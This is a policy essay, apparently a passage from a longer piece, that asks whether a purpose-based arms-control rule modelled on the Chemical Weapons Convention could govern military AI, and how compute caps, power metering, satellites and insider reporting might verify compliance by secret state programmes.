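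Zanders expected a default ban to end the haggling over how many uranium-enrichment centrifuges a country may run. That seems too hopeful, because under the types-and-quantities test someone would still have to decide how many centrifuges a country's reactors justified, though the country would at least have to supply the justification. His stronger point is that the same rule would apply to countries with and without nuclear weapons, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty treats them differently.

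Uranium suits the criterion better than AI does, because inspectors can measure how enriched it is. Uranium enriched to 4 per cent can fuel a power station but cannot make a bomb, while a stock at 90 per cent needs a more unusual explanation, such as a submarine reactor. Secrecy is also better evidence of a military purpose for uranium than for AI. *Does Iran Have an "Inalienable Right" to Enrich Uranium?*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, treats concealment as an important sign of such a purpose. A power company has little reason to hide a fuel plant, but an intelligence agency hides nearly everything, including AI used for ordinary tasks such as translation.

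Zanders said that a ban on use has to come first, as he does for chemical weapons. A 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons for its members, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. His suggestion is a precedent only for the wording, because no government has tried it.

### An illustrative clause

The wording below is an invented example modelled on Article II of the CWC. It does not come from any government or campaign. Other drafters might well choose different capabilities and purposes.

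> 1. A covered system is any AI system, regardless of its holder, origin or method of production, that can do any of the following, or could after inexpensive modification:
> (a) design a chemical or biological weapon, or guide a non-expert through making one;
> (b) break into and disable critical infrastructure with little human help;
> (c) carry out most of the research needed to build a more capable AI system.
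>
> 2. No party shall develop, acquire, keep or use a covered system except for a permitted purpose, and then only while its capabilities, training compute, number of running copies and access controls are consistent with that purpose.
>
> 3. The permitted purposes are:
> (a) medicine, education, industry and other peaceful purposes;
> (b) protective purposes directly related to defence against covered systems, including testing;
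> (c) military and intelligence purposes that do not depend on the capabilities in paragraph 1.
>
> 4. Parties shall treat any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP as the development of a covered system until tests of the resulting model show otherwise.

Paragraph 1 corresponds to the CWC's definition of a toxic chemical. In the OPCW's text, that definition applies to chemicals produced "in facilities, in munitions or elsewhere". The AI version would likewise cover a system in a company's data centre, an army bunker or a drone, regardless of who owns it or whether it is secret. Purpose matters only in paragraph 3, which exempts some of the covered systems.

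The check in paragraph 2 replaces the types-and-quantities test. Tested capabilities correspond to the type of a chemical, and training compute and the number of running copies are the closest equivalents to its quantity. The number of stored copies would be a poor measure because anyone who has the model can make more, whereas every running copy needs chips. Access controls determine who can use a system and for what. They matter because a change of settings may cause a copy that refuses hacking requests to carry them out.

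Paragraph 3(c) adapts the CWC's rule for military purposes, which allows poisonous rocket fuel. An army could similarly use a covered system to schedule deliveries of spare parts, even if the system could also attack a power grid.

Paragraph 4 draws on the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists that threshold as in force and an American reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as revoked.

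Officials could instead release systems one at a time, without a list of purposes. Scher and colleagues describe an American precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted all information about making atomic weapons by default, even if a private company had produced it. A commission could release whatever it judged safe to publish. This approach would avoid arguments over the meaning of "protective", but if governments ran their own commissions, each would judge its own secret programmes.

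### Judging what a system can do

The closest existing parallel to paragraph 1 is a definition of "AI weaponization" that *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) proposes for American policy. It covers the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, as well as any system with an "objective immediate capability" to do so, "regardless of the developer's stated intent". The definition does not depend on how much compute went into training.

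Under Gupta and Reddie's definition, either a hostile intention or a dangerous capability is enough to make a system weaponised. Under the general purpose criterion, something dangerous can still be lawful if its purpose is legitimate. A company that kept a dangerous model solely to test its own defences would therefore have a weaponised system under their definition but a lawful one under the illustrative clause.

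Capability is harder to establish for AI than for chemicals. Chlorine's toxicity doesn't change, but a model's abilities depend partly on the software around it. Ansari notes that developers can add capability after training by giving a model tools and memory or by letting it try a problem many times, so a result that once took 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴. A system could therefore come under paragraph 1 without anyone altering the model.

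The words "cheap modification" serve the same purpose as the CWC's rule on precursors. Gupta and Reddie similarly would include a system that needs only minor changes to become dangerous, but exclude a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining before it could pick out military targets. Without a limit like this, almost every large model would count.

Testers would also have to measure the right thing. Gupta and Reddie criticise a well-known test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, because it mostly measures a model's knowledge. A model may answer hard chemistry questions and still be unable to plan the work, so they want tests that give models whole tasks to complete. A hacking test, for example, would check whether a model can break into a practice system.

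Developers can run such tests only after a model exists, which is partly why Scher and colleagues chose a compute limit for their draft treaty. Paragraph 4 uses compute only as a sign that a model needs testing. Unlike the MIRI draft, it creates no presumption about the developer's aim, so a hospital group that trained a very large model would only have to test it and perhaps explain its purpose.

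### What does the compute figure reveal?

Suppose a government trains a model with 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, on 2 × 10¹³ tokens, the words and word fragments in its data. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter and token. About two of the six go into making a prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The total is:

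6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

For a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the rule gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. This matches the European Commission's example, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the rule counts only the parameters used.

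A run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is twelve times the threshold in paragraph 4 and 120 times the limit in the MIRI draft. It would take a cluster of 30,000 H100s, a common type of AI chip, about three months at half its maximum speed. Very few organisations could afford that, so an inspector who knew only the FLOP figure could conclude that a large company or a state was behind the run.

The inspector would still know almost nothing about the model's purpose. The compute figure would be the same whether the tokens came from diplomatic cables, computer code or novels, and it would hardly change if the developers later retrained the model for another job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts such fine-tuning at typically less than 1 per cent of the original compute. Adding 1 per cent to 1.2 × 10²⁶ still gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ after rounding, so a translation model and a version of it retrained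 to attack power grids could have identical entries in an official register. The training data and the tasks that developers rewarded would be much better evidence of purpose, as the altered fittings are for a chlorine cylinder.

### A classified translation model

Suppose an intelligence agency builds a model that only translates intercepted messages into English, and keeps both its existence and its training data secret. If tests show that the model cannot do anything listed in paragraph 1, the clause does not cover it, so the agency does not need a permitted purpose.

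The European Commission treats narrow civilian models in a similar way. Its guidelines use training compute of 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model which generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose, though its *General FAQ* says this is not an absolute rule. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the example of a transcription model, which does not count as general-purpose if it lacks general capabilities, however much compute its training took.

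The case is harder if the agency adapts a large general model, perhaps because broad knowledge helps with slang and technical terms. Such a model might also be able to write hacking tools, in which case the clause would cover it. Paragraph 3(c) permits the translation work, which does not depend on hacking, but the agency would have to show that the system was consistent with that work. Other governments might ask why translators need a model that could disable a power grid. The agency could fairly answer that no model without the extra abilities translates as well. Its best evidence would then be access controls that let staff submit only texts and receive only translations, which would put the other abilities largely out of reach.

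### A secret run to automate AI research

Suppose a defence ministry starts a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to build a system that can do the work of AI researchers. There would be no finished system to test yet, but paragraph 2 bans development as well as possession, so the clause would apply from the start. The ministry's plans would show what it was trying to build, and the size of the run would trigger paragraph 4 even if the plans were vague.

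The ministry could not rely on paragraph 3(c), because the project depends on a listed capability. It would probably call the work protective and argue that it had to learn what a rival's system could do. The CIA justified its model germ bomb in much the same way. A protective study might need a few copies on isolated machines, but not thousands of copies designing the ministry's next model. The ministry would also find it very hard to explain a direct connection to the cluster that would train that model.

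This result depends on a few words in the list of purposes. If paragraph 3(b) listed "national defence", the ministry would have little left to explain, because every government regards its own military AI programmes as serving national defence. The disputes over secret biodefence and the CWC's loosely worded exemption for law enforcement suggest that governments would use any latitude in the wording.

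Paragraph 3(a) has a gap too, because a company might automate AI research to sell better software, which is an industrial purpose. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before anyone builds a system that can automate it, since they fear such a system could quickly lead to superintelligence. If they are right, the treaty should ban this capability outright. A purpose test suits the capability only if the main danger is that one government would use the system against others.

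### A commercial model inside an intelligence agency

The third case is close to what governments already do. In May 2026 eight American companies agreed to put their most advanced AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) adds that officials expected the tools to support warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations".

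Suppose an intelligence agency receives a copy of a commercial model that can break into infrastructure. The agency's copy is identical to the company's, like two drums of chlorine from the same factory, and paragraph 1 covers both. The company's copy is lawful as long as the company uses it to serve ordinary customers and blocks hacking requests. The agency needs its own permitted purpose, because receiving the file does not give it the company's.

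Testing would be one such purpose. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, has a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing models. Studying a model's hacking ability to defend against it would be protective. But once an agency has a copy for testing, its staff could use the same copy to attack another country's power grid.

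The greatest obstacle to using the criterion for AI is probably that a model may have no single purpose. Each kilogram of a chemical goes to one use, but a model is not used up, and it can translate for one user while it breaks into a network for another. Changing the purpose of chlorine also usually requires someone to move or alter a cylinder, whereas changing the purpose of a model may take only a different request.

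Drafters could avoid this problem by applying the purpose test to each deployment, meaning a copy of the model together with its users, tools and access controls. The agency might then have one lawful deployment for testing and another for translation, and would break the rule if it used either for an attack. This works in principle, but the agency would control the settings that separate its deployments.

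Someone outside the agency can sometimes restrict its access. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that this happened to the NSA in June with a model from the AI company Anthropic. But the agency's own government imposed that restriction, and a foreign government would have no such power.

A supplier could also try to limit the purpose by contract. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon left Anthropic out of the May agreements because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use. The other companies agreed to what the Pentagon described as "lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop. That phrase would be a poor permitted purpose in a treaty, since each government largely decides what its own law allows its agencies to do.

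### Which purposes would governments give up?

The clause would restrain governments only if they agreed to give something up. For paragraph 1(a), they have already done so, because the BWC and CWC ban the weapons that such a system would help to make. Paragraph 1(b) would require them to renounce AI attacks on each other's infrastructure, which some may want to keep as an option in war. No treaty forbids governments from automating AI research.

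The list of capabilities would also have to be short. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington research group CNAS, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that a ban on all military uses is probably infeasible. Gupta and Reddie's "asymmetric advantage" could cover intelligence analysis and logistics. If a treaty used it as the first step, armies would demand exemptions for most of their ordinary work, and these would soon be broad enough to cover the dangerous programmes too.

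A version limited to paragraph 1(a) looks the most achievable. It would also fill a gap in the two existing treaties, which do not require a defence ministry to justify a model trained to find the most harmful germs or chemicals. Under the clause, the ministry would need a protective purpose from the day it began building the model.

### Would a flat ban be simpler?

A ban on all training above a fixed amount of compute needs no purpose test, so a ministry could not escape it by claiming that its training was for defence. This is a large advantage against a secret state programme. Scher and colleagues add that numerical limits prevent disputes over wording, and cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

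Governments would still have to choose the compute cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposed caps from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. But negotiators would argue over the cap only once, whereas under a purpose test they would have to argue over every suspicious programme.

A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would treat the three cases differently from the illustrative clause. It would ban both the translation model and the research run if each took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would not affect the copied commercial model, because copying a model requires no training. If developers had trained the original before the cap took effect, any number of agencies could run it for any purpose.

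*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out two conditions for a training limit to work: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and models below the limit must not be dangerous. The first condition would fail if developers learned to spread a run across many small clusters, each within its own limit. The second could fail if better training methods made models below the limit dangerous. The MIRI draft tries to preserve both conditions by restricting research, which makes it much more intrusive than a treaty that only limits the size of training runs.

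No practical compute cap would catch small specialised systems. Gupta and Reddie point out that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware. These models are about a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models, and a cap low enough to catch them would also ban a vast amount of harmless software. The illustrative clause does not cover military targeting either, but drafters could add it to paragraph 1 if governments ever agreed to limit it.

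A treaty could combine a cap with a purpose test, as the CWC does by limiting Schedule 1 chemicals to one tonne and requiring a justification even for smaller amounts. For AI, the cap would stop the largest runs, and the purpose test would apply to any dangerous system below it, including copies of older models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft, would allow this by letting states, alone or in groups, add their own rules based on dangerous capabilities or on the field in which a system can be used.

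## Could anyone tell whether a secret AI programme was complying?

A purpose test for AI, with or without a cap on compute, would restrain governments only if they signed it and could check one another's compliance. In a general theory of when governments can reach and verify arms control agreements, published in 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two features of a technology limit what a treaty can do.

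The first factor is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. Heavy guns and armour distinguish a battleship from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart.

The second feature, which Vaynman and Volpe call integration, is how widely armies and industry use the technology. Inspectors at a nuclear fuel plant learn little about anything except nuclear fuel. Inspectors who examine a technology that a country uses in most of its weapons and products may also learn how to defeat the weapons or copy the products, so governments are reluctant to let them in.

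The worst case combines the two problems, because the treaty then needs close inspections that governments consider too dangerous to allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". They sorted 24 weapons technologies by both features and compared the results with the history of arms control:

| | Narrow uses | Wide uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft, tanks: limits with no inspections or restricted ones |
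| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology: limits, often with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970, modern biology: almost no limits |

### The evidence for the theory

Rockets are a good test because missiles and space rockets were hard to tell apart at first and became easier to distinguish later. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos and space rockets had their own well-known launch sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

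Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite and repair it could also wreck it, and armed forces depended on satellites for much of their work. American officials thought a ban would need inspections, but feared that inspections would expose military secrets.

Chemical weapons were easier to control because armies gave them a narrow role. CWC inspectors could look closely at chemical plants without learning much about a country's other forces. The pressure to limit inspections came mainly from industry, which wanted to protect trade secrets.

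Vaynman and Volpe put biology in the same group as chemistry until 1953 and in the dead zone afterwards, when molecular biology spread through medicine and industry. This distinction between chemistry and biology seems weak, since they also write that armies confined both chemical and biological weapons to specialised units.

Their one exception is the BWC, a treaty on a dead-zone technology. They count it as support because it has never had effective verification, which is reasonable if the theory is about inspections. But the BWC also shows that governments will sometimes sign a ban they cannot check, which matters for any AI rule modelled on it.

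AI was not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe predicted that it would fall in the dead zone. They expected military AI to look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code, and they expected both armies and industry to use AI almost everywhere. Later developments support the prediction. The Pentagon now runs commercial companies' models on its classified networks, so some military and civilian systems are the same product.

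The theory implies that compliance with a purpose test would be harder to verify than compliance with a flat cap. Inspectors applying a purpose test must tell lawful uses from unlawful ones, which AI makes difficult. Under a cap they would only have to find the large training runs and measure them, though they would still need access to sensitive sites.

### Chips, buildings and power

Training a very large model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced chips, and three companies make the memory they need. The research group Epoch AI, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, counted 20.2 million such chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them but could place only 15 per cent of the total in particular buildings.

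Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace most of the rest and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That would fill more than thirty clusters of 30,000 chips, each able to train the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model of the earlier example in three months. Many of the missing chips probably belong to small firms with nothing to hide, so a million is an upper limit on what a secret programme could have.

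Large data centres are also hard to hide. A data centre that draws about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW, which would show up in a study of the power grid. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large sites are.

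The table compares what satellites can detect with what a site of each size could do. The times assume that each chip runs at half its maximum speed, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Retraining means adapting the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model to a new task using 1 per cent of the original compute.

| H100s at the site | Power | Can satellites pick it out? | Time for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run | Time for the retraining |
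|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Over 100 MW | Yes | 2 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually | 3 weeks | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Probably not | 8 months | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 6 years | 9 months |

The satellite estimates rest largely on one open study, whose software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government making a serious effort could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

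Once inspectors know about a site, a power meter outside the operator's control could help show what the site is doing. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Power use has no such steady rhythm when chips are answering users' requests. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested software that looks for this rhythm. It recognised at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

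A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false alarm rate of about 1% per period would produce about three false alarms a day at every compliant site. By combining a whole day's readings, the researchers could set the rate at one in a thousand. However, they used simulated data, and any other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm. The meter could show that a site declared as a translation service was probably training a model, but not what the model was for.

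### People and agreed questions

Large AI projects also need many people. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including most of the staff who build and maintain data centres. They propose showing employees, in confidence, parts of their employer's declarations so that the employees can recognise false statements. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them.

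The same researchers propose limiting interviews to a narrow set of questions approved by both sides. An inspector might ask whether a site had trained any undeclared model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A technician in a classified programme could answer truthfully without revealing what the models do. CWC inspectors already have a right to interview staff at the plants they visit.

Computers could handle some questions in a similar way. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster that the inspectors and the inspected country would guard together. The inspectors would control the machines, and the country would control what left the room. The country would load its model and data, the inspectors would run an agreed test, and only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", would come out.

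This would address the fear of exposing secrets, which Vaynman and Volpe think will prevent controls on AI. It suits the first step of the general purpose criterion best, because a test can show whether a model can break into a power grid. The second step requires an argument about whether a translation service needs a model that powerful, which a pass-or-fail result cannot settle. An intelligence agency might also refuse to load its most secret model onto a rival's machines, whatever the safeguards.

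Much of this equipment does not yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the tools that a treaty would most need, such as tamper-resistant meters built into chips, among the least developed. It cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the methods vary in maturity and that it will take more research and testing to find arrangements both countries can accept.

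### What would stay hidden

An AI programme's purpose is the hardest thing about it to observe from outside. Chips, electricity use and staff numbers indicate purpose no better than the compute figure does. Training data and internal plans would be better evidence, but the people running a classified programme most want to protect these.

Copied models are another problem. At one or two bytes per parameter, the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would fit on a few ordinary disks. Someone could copy it from a company's data centre to a military one without leaving any trace in chip sales or power use. A small team of specialists would need only a few chips to run it, far fewer than a service for millions of people would need.

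Retraining would be almost as hard to detect. As the table shows, a site with 1,000 chips could do it in about four weeks, and satellites would probably miss a site that small. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly because checking smaller ones would mean intruding on ordinary computing. They concede that small systems may often be enough for narrow military tasks.

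Research can require even less computing power. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, so serious projects eventually need more chips.

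The illustrative clause is a poor fit with what outsiders can detect. They have a fair chance of noticing the training run that paragraph 4 would cover. They would have little chance of noticing that an agency had changed the use of a lawful model, even though the general purpose criterion is meant to catch such changes of purpose.

### Would governments sign?

Governments banned chemical and biological weapons after coming to see them as shameful and, for the most part, not very useful. The United States gave up biological weapons before the BWC existed. In 1990, two years before negotiators finished the CWC, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks.

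Military demand for AI is rising. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, even as their countries compete for supremacy in the technology. Such a rule assumes that armies will use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the rule will work.

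The November agreement is close to what Vaynman and Volpe recommend for dead-zone technologies, which is to regulate what governments do with them without restricting possession. They admit that this approach lets others respond only after the damage is done. A rule about human involvement may be even harder to enforce, because a missile strike looks the same from outside whether an officer or a program chose the target.

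A purpose test would also rule out very little until governments renounced some military use of AI, as they had renounced poison warfare. They seem unlikely to do so while demand keeps rising.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 pushed the United States and the Soviet Union towards arms control, and an AI disaster or near-disaster might do the same for today's rivals. Governments might also accept limits because they fear losing control of their own systems, but that would be a reason to choose a flat cap over a purpose test.

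### Is a rule worth having if nobody can check it?

Even an unverified rule gives officials and lawyers a reason to refuse work it may prohibit, though it might not stop those who are determined to go ahead. An American army institute turned down the Russian anthrax work because of doubts about whether the BWC allowed it, although no inspector could have discovered the work. The CIA's lawyers, however, approved the model germ bomb.

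Scher suggests reinforcing the duty with public orders from leaders. In 1973 James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. A president could similarly declare that secretly doing banned AI work is a serious offence, even for staff following a superior's orders. Scher also guesses that criminal penalties would cut work on the most advanced AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate is least convincing for a secret state programme, because the government that ordered the work would also have to prosecute it.

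A rule also lets insiders recognise a violation and gives them somewhere to report it. Scher takes as his model an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He adds that a treaty could promise asylum to informants and their families.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the risk of relying on insiders to report violations. It employed far more people than any AI project Baker and colleagues counted, yet it ran for many years before a defector described it in detail. Soviet scientists had no safe way to report anything, so a treaty with protected channels might do better. But a government that intends to cheat is the least likely to leave those channels open. The treaty's wording matters too. An engineer can usually tell that a training run is enormous but may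 never learn what the model is for, so a breach of a size limit would probably be easier to report than a breach of a ban based on purpose.

A cluster of 100,000 chips is much harder to hide than a flask of anthrax, which gives an AI treaty a real advantage over the BWC for the largest training runs. That advantage may not last if the compute needed to reach a given level of danger keeps falling to a third each year. The work chips do per unit of electricity also grows about 1.6-fold each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If both trends continue, a project that needs 10 MW today would need about 2 MW a year from now, and satellites would probably miss it.

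### What evidence would settle the argument?

Field trials would test the claims about detection. Engineers could install power meters at working data centres and have one team run undeclared training. A second team would try to spot it without being told when or where it was happening. The results would replace Kimpson and colleagues' simulations with real error rates. Governments could run a similar contest for satellites, using sites of known size. If searchers regularly found well-hidden clusters of 10,000 chips, the case for a verified cap would be much stronger.

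A rule based on purpose needs a different trial. Inspectors would receive only the agreed answers and test results from several real deployments, some secretly set up for a forbidden use, and would have to identify those that broke the rule. If they did no better than chance, Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism would be justified for this kind of rule, no matter how well the meters worked.

Old government files could show how often defence officials dropped or changed a project because their lawyers said it would breach the BWC. That would indicate how much an unverified duty affects what governments do. The public record contains only a handful of such cases, and most come from the United States, where reporters and former officials could talk about them.

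The political question, whether governments would give up any military use of AI, may be the easiest to test. Negotiators could ask the United States and China each to name one use it would give up and to accept a list of permitted purposes that excludes that use. If neither would, better detection would not help, because inspectors would have no forbidden purpose to look for.
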